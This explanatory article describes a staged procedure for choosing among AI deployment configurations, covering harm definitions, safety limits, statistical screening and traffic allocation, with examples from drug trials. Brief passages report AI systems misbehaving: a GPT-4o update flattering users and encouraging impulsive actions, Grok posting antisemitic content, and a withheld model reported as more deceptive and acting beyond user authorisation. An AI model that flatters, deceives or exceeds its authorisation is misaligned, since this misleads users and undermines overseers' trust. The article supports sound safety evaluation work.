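# Choosing among AI system configurations in deployment: safety screening followed by adaptive traffic allocation

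## What the procedure is and where its designs come from

A configuration is a fixed combination of model version, system prompt, settings, filters and permissions under which an AI system runs. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Settings include the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and the reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning the model can write before it answers. Filters block some inputs or outputs, and permissions determine which tools, such as web search, the model can use. An operator usually has to choose one of several configurations that could serve its users.

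An operator can choose cautiously among AI system configurations by first testing each one against a safety limit, then exposing those that pass to a little live traffic, and then moving traffic towards the most useful of them while still watching for harm. Most of the statistical methods come from other fields, especially early-phase drug trials.

The word "fixed" in the definition is strict. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of a system that matches patients to medical studies, held the code, prompt, model, decoding settings and retrieval settings constant for each test. It recommends treating any substantive change to the model, prompts or retrieval module as a new version that must be validated again before clinical use. Under that rule, rewriting one paragraph of a system prompt can create a new candidate.

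### Same weights, different risk

A model's safety can depend on how it is configured as well as how it was trained. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models with a setting that makes them "think" before answering. Each model received harmful requests with thinking off and then on, with no change to its weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, an automated judge labelled 31.7% of final answers unsafe with thinking off and 40.8% with it on. The rise was smaller at the other sizes (47.1% to 52.8%, 16.4% to 18.9%, and 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest). The difference was significant in paired tests at every size except the largest. The requests were chosen to provoke harmful answers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get unsafe answers.

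More reasoning can also make a model safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that another open model responded safely more often as its reasoning effort increased. An operator therefore cannot tell from the reasoning setting alone whether risk will rise or fall.

Instructions and surrounding code matter as much as numerical settings. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had introduced deprecated instructions, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs* reports that xAI said the code was unrelated to Grok's core language model.

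Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder case. In April 2026 the company added a line capping reply length to its coding tool's system prompt. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. The line reduced coding quality rather than safety, but one that made replies more harmful could get past a narrow set of tests in the same way.

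### A running example

Suppose a company runs a health-information assistant. Its current configuration, the incumbent, is C0, and the team has six candidates to replace it.

| Configuration | How it differs from C0 |
|---|---|
| C0 | The incumbent: current model, standard prompt, short reasoning budget, no web search |
| C1 | Reasoning budget doubled |
| C2 | Reasoning budget quadrupled |
| C3 | Lower sampling temperature |
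| C4 | Prompt rewritten to answer directly and refer fewer questions to a doctor |
| C5 | Permission to search the web |
| C6 | Newer model version, with C4's prompt and web search |

The harm rate is the share of conversations with seriously misleading replies, and the team sets a safety limit of 2%. The team measures usefulness as the share of questions resolved. All the numbers in the example are invented, and a 2% limit would be far too high for some kinds of medical error.

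### The stages

1. The team lists the candidates and freezes each one.
2. It defines the harm, decides how to measure it and sets the limit, all before any results are in.
3. It screens the candidates offline, on test questions with no user at the other end, and applies a gate: a rule, written down beforehand, for deciding from the test data which of them may go on.
4. It gives the candidates that pass a small share of live traffic. C0 keeps the rest, and takes back everything if a candidate turns out to do harm.
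5. It shifts traffic among the surviving candidates towards those that resolve the most questions. This is adaptive allocation.
6. It keeps checking the harm rate for as long as the chosen configuration runs.

The procedure doesn't consider usefulness until the fifth stage. If C6 resolves far more questions than any other configuration but misleads users in 3% of conversations, the earlier stages should eliminate it before anyone compares it with C1.

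The second stage is easy to rush, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can follow. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update involved new training, so it changed the model's weights. OpenAI already had offline evaluations, safety evaluations, expert testing and a small live test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and a series of checks offers little protection against a harm that nobody has thought to include.

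### Why not take the best score, or run an A/B test?

The simplest alternative is to score every candidate and release the one with the best average. If the score combines usefulness and harm, an increase in resolved questions can offset an increase in misleading replies, which a safety limit is meant to prevent.

Scoring only harm and choosing the candidate with the lowest observed rate avoids that trade, but the winner's observed rate will on average be lower than its true rate, because choosing the minimum favors lucky candidates as well as less harmful ones. Suppose all six candidates have a true harm rate of 3%, which is unacceptable, and the team tests each on 500 questions. Each should give about 15 seriously misleading replies, but the counts will vary by chance. The lowest of the six observed rates will average about 2.1%, and there is a 52% chance that at least one candidate will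 have an observed rate of 2% or less. The underestimate grows with more candidates and shrinks with more questions per candidate.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, show the effect on real data with a simple classifier. They set a maximum error rate of 0.2 and accepted a 10% chance of choosing a setting that exceeds it. When they chose the setting with the lowest observed error, it exceeded the limit in more than 10% of random splits of the data. A rule that accounted for sampling error kept that share within 10%.

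An ordinary A/B test has a different weakness, because it splits users at random between the old version and a new one and compares them only at a planned end date to see which did better. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, contrast this with a staged release at Uber, which continuously checks whether a feature is making anything worse. They also point out that a company that tests in a couple of cities is still at risk when it then releases to all of them. A month-long A/B test that sent half the users to C4 would expose them to the new prompt for the full month before anyone was due to look at the harm rate.

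### Where the designs come from

Multiple testing is the part of statistics that deals with lucky winners. It starts from a hypothesis, a claim that data can count against. For a safety gate, the hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, for example that C3's true harm rate is above 2%. Suppose C3 gives 4 seriously misleading replies in 500 test questions. If its true rate were exactly 2%, it would give 4 or fewer about 2.8% of the time. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the candidate were exactly at the limit. When the p-value is small enough, the team rejects the hypothesis and passes C3. A 5% cut-off is fair for one candidate, but if six candidates were all just over the limit and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 26%. Farzaneh and Simeone do the same calculation for an online shop that tries 50 useless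 changes at a 1% cut-off each, and get nearly 40%. The remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability that even one unsafe candidate passes. Learn-then-test, the framework at the centre of their monograph, applies this to the settings of trained models and returns a certified set of candidates instead of a single winner.

People often misread a p-value as the probability that C3 is unsafe. To calculate such a probability, the team needs a prior, a statement of what it believed before the test, which it updates with the data to get a posterior probability. With a flat prior, which treats all harm rates as equally plausible, 4 bad replies in 500 conversations give a posterior probability of about 97% that C3 is within the limit. A more suspicious team might start as if it had already seen 3 bad replies in 100 conversations, and would get about 95.5%. The difference is small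 because the test has 500 conversations and the prior counts for only 100. With 50 test conversations, the choice of prior would matter much more.

Staged rollouts come from software engineering, where they were meant to keep a bug from crashing an app for everyone at once. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a feature goes first to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and the share rises towards 100% while engineers monitor measures such as crashes and failed logins with a sequential test, which they can check repeatedly as data arrive without pushing its error rate above the stated level. If the test detects a regression, the developer or the system turns the feature off and users get the old version back. Stage four of the procedure uses the same arrangement and adds the harm rate to the monitored measures.

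The fifth stage uses a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several with unknown odds, and any coin used to test a poor machine can't be played on a good one. Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, describe this as a tension between learning and earning, and trace the problem to a 1933 paper that William Thompson wrote with medical treatments in mind. His rule, now called Thompson sampling, gives each option a share of traffic equal to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose C1 and C4 have both passed the gate, and C1 has resolved 13 of 20 questions and C4 14 of 20. From flat priors, the probability that C4 is better is only about 63%, so it gets about 63% of the next questions. If the counts were 130 and 140 out of 200, C4's share would be about 86%. Villar and Jacko call the use of bandit methods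 in actual clinical trials virtually non-existent, and the obstacles they list include weaker statistical power and possible bias in the estimates.

The procedure tests for safety first and benefit second, as early drug trials do. Phase I gives a drug to a small group to see what people can tolerate, and phase II looks for signs that it works (*Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, 2025). Phase I traditionally sought the maximum tolerated dose, on the assumption that higher doses work better. Sun and Li (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Bayesian Model-Assisted Two-Stage Designs*, explain that this suits chemotherapy but often fails for immunotherapies and targeted drugs, where a lower dose may work as well or better. Through Project Optimus, the US Food and Drug Administration now presses developers to look for the dose that best balances risk and benefit.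 Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, a benchmark of 617 cancer trials, judge that this and related shifts have made many earlier designs obsolete. The AI procedure's closest predecessor is perhaps the combined phase I/II trial that Yuan and Yin (2011) describe in *Bayesian Phase I/II Adaptively Randomized Oncology Trials with Combined Drugs*. It carries every tolerable dose forward, assigns more patients to the more effective ones, and closes any arm whose posterior probability of being tolerable falls too low.

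### How far the drug analogy goes

The toxicity ceiling in a dose-finding trial corresponds to the safety limit for an AI configuration. A dose can be safe but ineffective, just as a configuration can be safe but useless because it refuses every question. In both fields, the safest option may not be the most useful one, which is a good reason to keep several options after safety screening.

The analogy with drug trials is weakest on ordering. Sun and Li assume, as dose-finding designs commonly do, that toxicity rises with every increase in dose, so a trial can start at the lowest dose and move up. C3, C4 and C5 can't be ordered this way, because a lower temperature, a blunter prompt and a web search are different kinds of change, and nobody can say beforehand which is riskiest. C1 and C2 do differ in amount, but the larger amount may not be the riskier one, given the conflicting results on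 reasoning. Drug researchers have the same problem when they combine two drugs, because the order of toxicity among the combinations is unknown. Yuan and Yin addressed it by modelling joint toxicity from what earlier trials had established about each drug alone. A team that combines a new prompt with a new tool permission will seldom have such solid evidence about each change alone.

Screening AI configurations costs less than running a phase I trial. Villar and Jacko stress that recruiting patients is remarkably expensive, and phase I already puts people at risk. A team can run C1 to C6 through thousands of test questions without involving users, so it can require much stronger evidence at the safety screen than a phase I trial could. However, test questions are only a stand-in for what users will ask.

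The scale and speed of AI deployment make the operator's job harder. Villar and Jacko estimate that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to patients. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout of the sycophantic update took two days. Once the company decided to undo the update, doing so took about 24 hours. Even a configuration that stays within its limit can do a lot of harm at this scale. At a million conversations a day, a harm rate of 2% means 20,000 seriously misleading replies daily.

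## Deciding what counts as harm and how much is tolerated

A harm rate of 2% means little until the team has specified what it is counting, who judges whether a reply is harmful, and how severe the harm must be to count. If the team decides these things after seeing the results, it will know which definitions favour the candidate it already prefers, and that could bias its decisions.

### Candidates and units

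The team can first leave out any configuration that costs too much or answers too slowly to release. A longer list requires stronger evidence at the screening stage, but an extra candidate can still be worth including. For example, C6 changes the model, the prompt and the tools at once. C4 and C5 test the new prompt and the web search separately, but no candidate runs the newer model with the standard prompt and no search. If C6 fails, the team won't know whether the new model or the combination caused the failure.

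C0 should go through the same tests, even though it is already serving users. Without its harm rate, the team can't tell whether a candidate would cause more or less harm than C0 does.

The harm rate also needs a unit, because the same assistant can have very different rates per reply, per conversation and per user. Suppose 0.5% of C0's replies are seriously misleading and a conversation contains four replies. If the errors are independent, about 2% of conversations will contain at least one, and a user who has ten conversations a month will have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad reply that month. If the errors are concentrated among the same people, such as those who ask about one particular drug, the share of users harmed could be as low as 2%.

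The unit used to count harm can change how configurations rank. Suppose C4 settles a question in two replies and C0 takes four, and both mislead someone in 2% of conversations, with one bad reply each time. C4's rate per reply is 1% and C0's is 0.5%, so a limit per reply would penalise C4 for being brief. For a health assistant, the conversation is probably the best unit, because people act on the whole exchange. For an agent that books or buys things, the completed task makes more sense. Harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence on the assistant, must be counted per user.

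### What counts as harm, and who decides

A team that looks only for false statements will miss replies that leave out something vital. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. The harm is mild for actions rated 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9.

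Across 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, since the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Even so, omissions are a concern for C4, whose prompt tells the assistant to refer fewer questions to a doctor, because a reply can fail to send someone to the emergency room without saying anything false.

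Giving no advice can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who always recommends no action, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model. A configuration that refuses every question would score perfectly on a test that counts only false statements, but badly on one that counts omissions.

On this benchmark, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians call it severe; otherwise it drops by one level. Wu and colleagues chose this strict rule because severe ratings are noisy, but it can also downgrade errors that are truly severe. If each physician independently recognises a severe harm 80% of the time, all three will do so in only 51% of cases, whereas at least two will in 90%. An operator who worries most about missing severe harms might prefer a majority vote.

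Physicians can't read thousands of test conversations for every candidate, so a model, called an automatic judge, will do most of the scoring. The judge in *First, do NOHARM* agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Other judges agree less. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open models score medical answers written by one of the five. Each model scored seven kinds of harm, including informational, psychological and privacy harm, from 0 to 1. An answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, and another's scores for informational harm were 40% of the average. A median limits the influence of one or two unusual jurors, but it can't remove an error that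 most of them share.

The choice of questions also made a large difference. The jury flagged 13.4% of the model's answers to one set of medical exam questions as critical, but only 2.9% of its answers to questions about biomedical research. A safety limit should therefore specify the test questions and the judge along with the number.

### An absolute limit or a comparison with the incumbent

An absolute limit is a fixed number, such as 2%. A relative limit compares the candidate with C0, for example by allowing at most 0.3 percentage points more harm. If C0 misleads users in 3% of conversations, a candidate at 2.3% would fail an absolute limit of 2%, leaving users with the worse system, but would meet the relative limit. However, relative limits can allow harm to accumulate across releases. If C0's harm rate is 1% and each of five successive releases adds the permitted 0.3 points, the last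 will be at 2.5% even though every release met the limit.

Applying both limits prevents the drift. The team then needs an exception for when C0 itself exceeds the absolute limit, and should write it down in advance too.

A comparison also needs more data. With 2,000 conversations and a harm rate of 1.5%, the standard error of the estimate (its typical chance error) is about 0.27 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.38 points, larger than the 0.3-point margin. Giving both configurations the same questions usually helps, because a hard question then affects both estimates.

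OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is a recent example of a developer applying its own limit. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal safety evaluations. This suggests a relative limit. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described an absolute one, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

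The bar seems to depend on who will use the model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as describing an "extremely high bar" for models that ship to users. OpenAI halted the release even though the model had improved in one respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports progress on "model laziness", which sets in when a task becomes difficult, and a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised action.

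These press accounts identify the behaviours that counted against the model, but they don't name the two evaluations or give a score, cut-off or margin of error. An outsider can't tell by how much the model missed the limit, or whether OpenAI had set the limit before testing.

### When harm comes in degrees

A yes-or-no count of harm gives a wrong pharmacy opening time the same weight as a missed heart attack. Suppose the team counts every misleading reply as harm and finds that C3 and C4 each harm 1% of users. Among 100,000 users, C3 does trivial harm to 1,000, while C4 does trivial harm to 900 and harm that could put someone in hospital to the other 100. Both configurations pass a 2% limit on the harm rate.

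Counting only grave harm would distinguish the configurations, but it would also give a perfect score to one that moderately harmed a fifth of its users. Wherever the team sets the cutoff, the score ignores differences in severity among harms above it and among those below it.

There are several ways to keep that information. The table scores no harm as 0, trivial harm as 1 and grave harm as 100. Its limits are invented.

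| Measure | C3 | C4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users with any harm | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Share with grave harm | 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Mean harm score | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile of the score | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 99.95th percentile of the score | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Mean score of the worst-off 1% | 1 | 10.9 | 5 |

### Separate limits for each level

The simplest remedy is to set one limit for any harm and a much lower one for grave harm:

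share with any harm ≤ 2%, and share with grave harm ≤ 0.05%

C4 fails without anyone having to decide how many trivial harms equal a grave one. Keeping the severity levels separate can also show what an average would hide. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether models repeat harmful advice that a clinician has shown them, and reported results for a "death" tier separately. For 10 of 21 models, keeping only the advice a model gave consistently would have removed every harmful recommendation in that tier.

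The drawback is the amount of data required. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of grave harm is below 0.05%, the team needs about 6,000 test cases with no grave harm. A configuration whose true rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of passing this test.

### A weighted score

A weighted score adds up the levels and puts a limit on the mean:

mean harm score = sum over levels of (weight of the level × share of users at that level)

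C4's score is 1 × 0.009 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.109, about eleven times C3's score and more than twice the limit. Whether C4 passes depends on the weight given to grave harm, and it fails for any weight above 41. If grave harm counted only 10 times as much as trivial harm, C4 would score 0.019 and pass.

Some drug trials combine the grades of several side effects into one nearly continuous score per patient. *Two-Stage Adaptive Dose-Finding Clinical Trial Design* (Vanderbeek, 2021) documents software that does this. In its example, two kinds of side effect carry weights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5 at grades 1 to 4. A third kind carries no weight until grade 3, where it gets 0.5. In the yes-or-no version of the same example, the first two kinds count as harm only from grade 3, so a patient with both at grade 2 would be recorded as unharmed.

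The example also specifies an acceptable mean score, 0.10, and an unacceptable one, 0.35. An AI team could also set two values, since a test can distinguish between values some distance apart much more easily than it can tell whether a configuration is just above or below a single threshold.

### Limits on the tail

The mean can look fine while a few users fare very badly. Farzaneh and Simeone allow the limit to apply to another statistic, such as a quantile or a tail probability. A quantile limit has this form:

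share of users whose harm score is below the threshold ≥ the required share

*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) treats a drug dose as acceptable if the share of patients whose toxicity score reaches a threshold is small enough. Suppose two doses both have a mean score of 40, the threshold is 60, and scores follow a bell curve. About 2% of patients will reach the threshold if the standard deviation is 10, and about 16% if it is 20. A trial that tolerates 10% would therefore reject the more variable dose. Lee's method assumes a bell curve so that it can estimate this share from few patients. Most conversations with an AI system would have a harm score of zero, so a bell curve would fit badly and the team should count the scores that reach the threshold instead.

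A quantile limit restricts how many users may exceed a score, but not how far they may exceed it. It can also miss a harm that is too rare to show up at the chosen percentile. C4's 99.9th percentile is 1, the same as C3's, because 99.9% of its users suffer trivial harm or none. The grave harm appears only at the 99.95th percentile. Averaging the scores of the worst-off 1% avoids both problems in this example, since C4's grave harms raise that average from 1 to 10.9.

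### Utility tables

A utility table scores harm and benefit together. Thall, Nguyen and Zinner (2017), in *Parametric dose standardization for optimizing two-agent combinations in a phase I–II trial*, designed a cancer trial with four levels of toxicity and four levels of tumour response. An oncologist gave each of the 16 combinations a value from 0 to 100, and colleagues reviewed the values without changing any. A tumour that shrinks by more than 30% with mild toxicity is worth 100. The same shrinkage with severe toxicity is worth 40, which is still more than the 25 for a growing tumour with mild toxicity. The design then looks for the dose with the highest mean utility:

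mean utility = sum over combinations of (utility of the combination × its probability)

The health assistant could have a smaller table.

| | Question not resolved | Question resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 40 | 100 |
| Trivial harm | 20 | 70 |
| Grave harm | 0 | 10 |

Suppose C3 resolves the questions of 60% of users and C4 those of 70%, and that harm is equally likely whether or not a question is resolved. C4 then has the higher mean utility, 81.7 against 75.7 for C3, even though it gravely harms 100 of every 100,000 users.

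Changing the table's values within its scale of 0 to 100 wouldn't help. A harm that happens to one user in 1,000 can lower the mean by at most 0.1 points, whereas each extra percentage point of resolved questions adds about 0.6. For C4 to lose, the team would have to value a grave harm at about −5,900. Thall and colleagues did not have this difficulty because they expected severe toxicity in 5% to 30% of patients, depending on the dose, which is common enough to affect the mean noticeably.

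### What the extra detail gains

Thall and colleagues also used simulations to test the effect of merging the levels. For each of 12 scenarios, they simulated 3,000 trials of up to 60 patients and scored the final choice of dose from 0 (the lowest true mean utility among the available doses) to 100 (the highest). In the ten scenarios with an acceptable dose, their four-level design averaged 79.5 and a two-level version averaged 75.

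The two-level version did as well or slightly better in four of those scenarios, but much worse in another, where it scored 61 against 80 and found the best dose in 15% of trials instead of 48%. A three-level version averaged 78, so most of the average gain came from adding a third level.

The comparison probably favors the four-level design, because it measured performance with that design's own utility table. Merging the levels removed detail about both benefit and toxicity, so the simulations can't show how much is gained by grading toxicity alone. An operator with thousands of test conversations has a simpler reason to grade harm, since no amount of yes-or-no data would let them distinguish C3 from C4.

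### Who chooses the weights

Each weight given to a harm is a value judgement. Thall and colleagues acknowledge that one oncologist made many subjective decisions to reduce many side effects to four levels. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa give informational harm a weight of 0.25 and epistemic harm, such as promoting pseudoscience, a weight of 0.05. They state that experts designed these weights rather than taking them from any single study, and that clinicians and ethicists should check them before anyone relies on them in practice.

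Averages also let benefits offset harms, which a safety limit is meant to prevent. In the utility example, C4 makes up for 100 grave harms with 10,000 extra resolved questions. Low scores on some kinds of harm can also offset a high score on another. With Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's weights, an answer with the worst possible informational score and no other harm would have a weighted total of only 0.25. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa avoid this problem by basing the verdict on the worst single kind of harm, so this answer still counts as critical.

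A hard cap on grave harm serves the same purpose for the operator. Thall and colleagues drop a dose, whatever its utility, if there is more than a 90% probability that over 45% of patients would suffer high or severe toxicity. Their design therefore keeps a dose until there is strong evidence that it is too toxic, which may suit patients with advanced cancer and few alternatives. An operator that already has a working C0 can be stricter and require proof that a candidate is below the cap. The operator would then eliminate C4, with its 0.1% rate of grave harm, before considering its utility.

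Setting the cap is also a value judgement, since a limit of 0.05% allows up to 50 grave harms per 100,000 users. But people can debate the limit without first agreeing on how many trivial harms equal a grave one.

For the remaining weights, the team can check whether other reasonable values would change the verdict. Thall and colleagues reran their simulations with two other utility tables. The table that favoured benefit led to bolder dose increases, with more tumour responses and more toxicity, and the one that favoured safety had the opposite effect. In the weighted-score example, C4 fails at any weight above 41, so the exact number doesn't matter if everyone the team consults thinks a grave harm is at least 100 times as bad as a trivial one. If some of them say 20, the team has to resolve the disagreement before testing anything.

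### Correcting for an automatic judge's errors

An automatic judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they distort a rate:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

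Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The team could take realistic error rates from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). If a harm judge had the same error rates and a configuration's true harm rate were 2%, the judge would flag 4.9% of conversations, and almost two-thirds of those would be harmless. Even a configuration that never caused harm would have a measured harm rate of 3.2%, so without a correction no candidate could be expected to pass a 2% limit. The correction converts 4.9% back to (0.049 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about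 2%.

A judge that misses most harms makes the judged rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions for customers, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. With a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms, a judged rate of 0.4% would mean a true rate of 2%. The judge reported no failures in one batch, and the paper argues that a reported 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. It also warns that a sensitivity measured per type of problem can't correct a rate measured per turn of a conversation.

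The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a human-labelled calibration set. Specificity matters far more here because most conversations are harmless. If the true specificity in the example were 99% instead of 96.8%, the corrected rate would be about 4.5%. If it were 95%, the corrected rate would fall slightly below zero. A sample of 94 harmless cases is too small to rule out either value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes this uncertainty in its results by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time.

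The formula also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A judge that flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often gives exactly zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need the two error rates separately:

corrected rate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judged rate on all test data − judged rate on the calibration set)

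The factor λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose humans find harm in 2.4% of 500 calibration conversations, and the judge flags 5.2% of the same conversations and 4.7% of 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 2.4 + (4.7 − 5.2), or 1.9%. The same calculation works for a mean harm score.

The team should have humans label some conversations from each of the six candidates, because the judge's error rates may differ between configurations. For example, the judge might flag C4's blunt replies as harmful more often, even when they are correct. Suppose C0 and C4 both have a true harm rate of 1.5%, but the judge's specificity is 96.8% on C0 and 95.5% on C4. It would report harm rates of 4.5% for C0 and 5.7% for C4. If the team corrected C4's rate using C0's calibration, the result would be 3%, and C4 would fail a 2% limit that it actually meets. A judge that accepted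 blunt replies too readily could cause the opposite error and let an unsafe C4 pass.

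## Screening the candidates before release

After defining harm and setting a limit, the team gives each of the six candidates 1,000 test conversations and counts those that contain a seriously misleading reply. It finds 4 for C1, 8 for C2, 10 for C3, 12 for C4, 18 for C5 and 25 for C6. The 2% limit allows 20 in 1,000, so if the team only compared the observed rates with the limit, it would pass every candidate except C6.

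That would be too lenient on C5. A configuration with a true harm rate of exactly 2% would produce 18 or fewer harmful conversations 38% of the time. Learn-then-test requires stronger evidence, and the requirement applies to the whole list of candidates at once. The "learn" step includes everything that produced the candidates, such as training, prompt writing and tuning, and the "test" step is a check on fresh data not used in any of that work. If someone wrote C4's prompt while looking at the test questions, C4's count would be too low and the guarantee would fail.

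### From counts to p-values

As before, the hypothesis for each candidate is that its true harm rate is above 2%. If the data are inconclusive, the hypothesis is not rejected and C0 continues to serve users.

When harm is a yes-or-no matter, the team can calculate the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution:

p-value = sum over j from 0 to k of [number of ways to choose j out of n] × L^j × (1 − L)^(n − j)

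Here n is the number of test conversations, k is the number of harmful ones and L is the limit. The hypothesis covers every rate above L, but the formula uses L itself because a higher rate would make a low count even less likely.

| Candidate | Harmful in 1,000 | Exact p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 4 | 0.000015 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | By both |
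| C2 | 8 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | By both |
| C3 | 10 | 0.0102 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | By Holm only |
| C4 | 12 | 0.038 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | No |
| C5 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.0083 | Not reached | No |
| C6 | 25 | 0.89 | 0.0083 | Not reached | No |

The binomial formula doesn't work for severity scores, which can take many values. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the team can use a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value:

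p-value = exp(−2 × n × (L − observed mean)²)

This applies when the observed mean is below the limit; otherwise the p-value is 1. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the scores are independent and lie within a known range, so the test is weak. C1's 4 harmful conversations give a p-value of 0.60. Even 1,000 conversations with no harmful ones would give 0.45, and the team would need 3,745 conversations, all harmless, to reach 0.05.

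The problem is much worse when grave harm has a very large weight. The weighted score in the last section ran from 0 to 100 with a limit of 0.05, which becomes 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's formula would then require about 6 million harmless conversations. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a p-value based on Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the scores' variance. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.0005 can't have a variance above 0.0005, and using this bound reduces the requirement to about 16,000. An operator using weighted scores should therefore choose the test as carefully as the weights.

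### Correcting for six candidates

If the team applied a separate p-value cut-off of 0.05 to each candidate, it would certify C1 to C4 but wouldn't control the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, giving a cut-off of 0.05 / 6, or 0.0083. Each unsafe candidate then has at most a 0.83% chance of passing. Even if all six were unsafe, the chance of at least one passing would be at most six times that, or 5%. This limit holds even if the results aren't independent, which is important because the team will probably give all six candidates the same questions. With this cut-off, C1 and C2 pass, and C3 narrowly fails.

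Holm's procedure gives the same protection but can pass more candidates. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. C3's p-value of 0.0102 is below the third cut-off of 0.0125, so C3 passes. C4's p-value is above the fourth cut-off, so the procedure stops there.

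Holm's cut-offs are larger than Bonferroni's, but they still keep the chance of certifying any unsafe candidate to at most 5%. Suppose m of the six candidates are unsafe. When Holm reaches the first unsafe candidate, at most 6 − m candidates have passed, so at least m are left and the cut-off is no higher than 0.05 / m. The chance that any of the m unsafe candidates has a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05 / m, or 5%. Holm always certifies everything that Bonferroni does, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

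C4's rejection is somewhat unfair. C4 would have passed if the team had tested it alone. It would also have passed under Holm if the team had left out C5 and C6, because its cut-off would then have been 0.05. Those two candidates were the weakest, and testing them provided no information about C4. The team could have left out unpromising candidates before testing, but it can't remove them now, because dropping candidates after seeing their results would bring back the error that the correction is meant to control.

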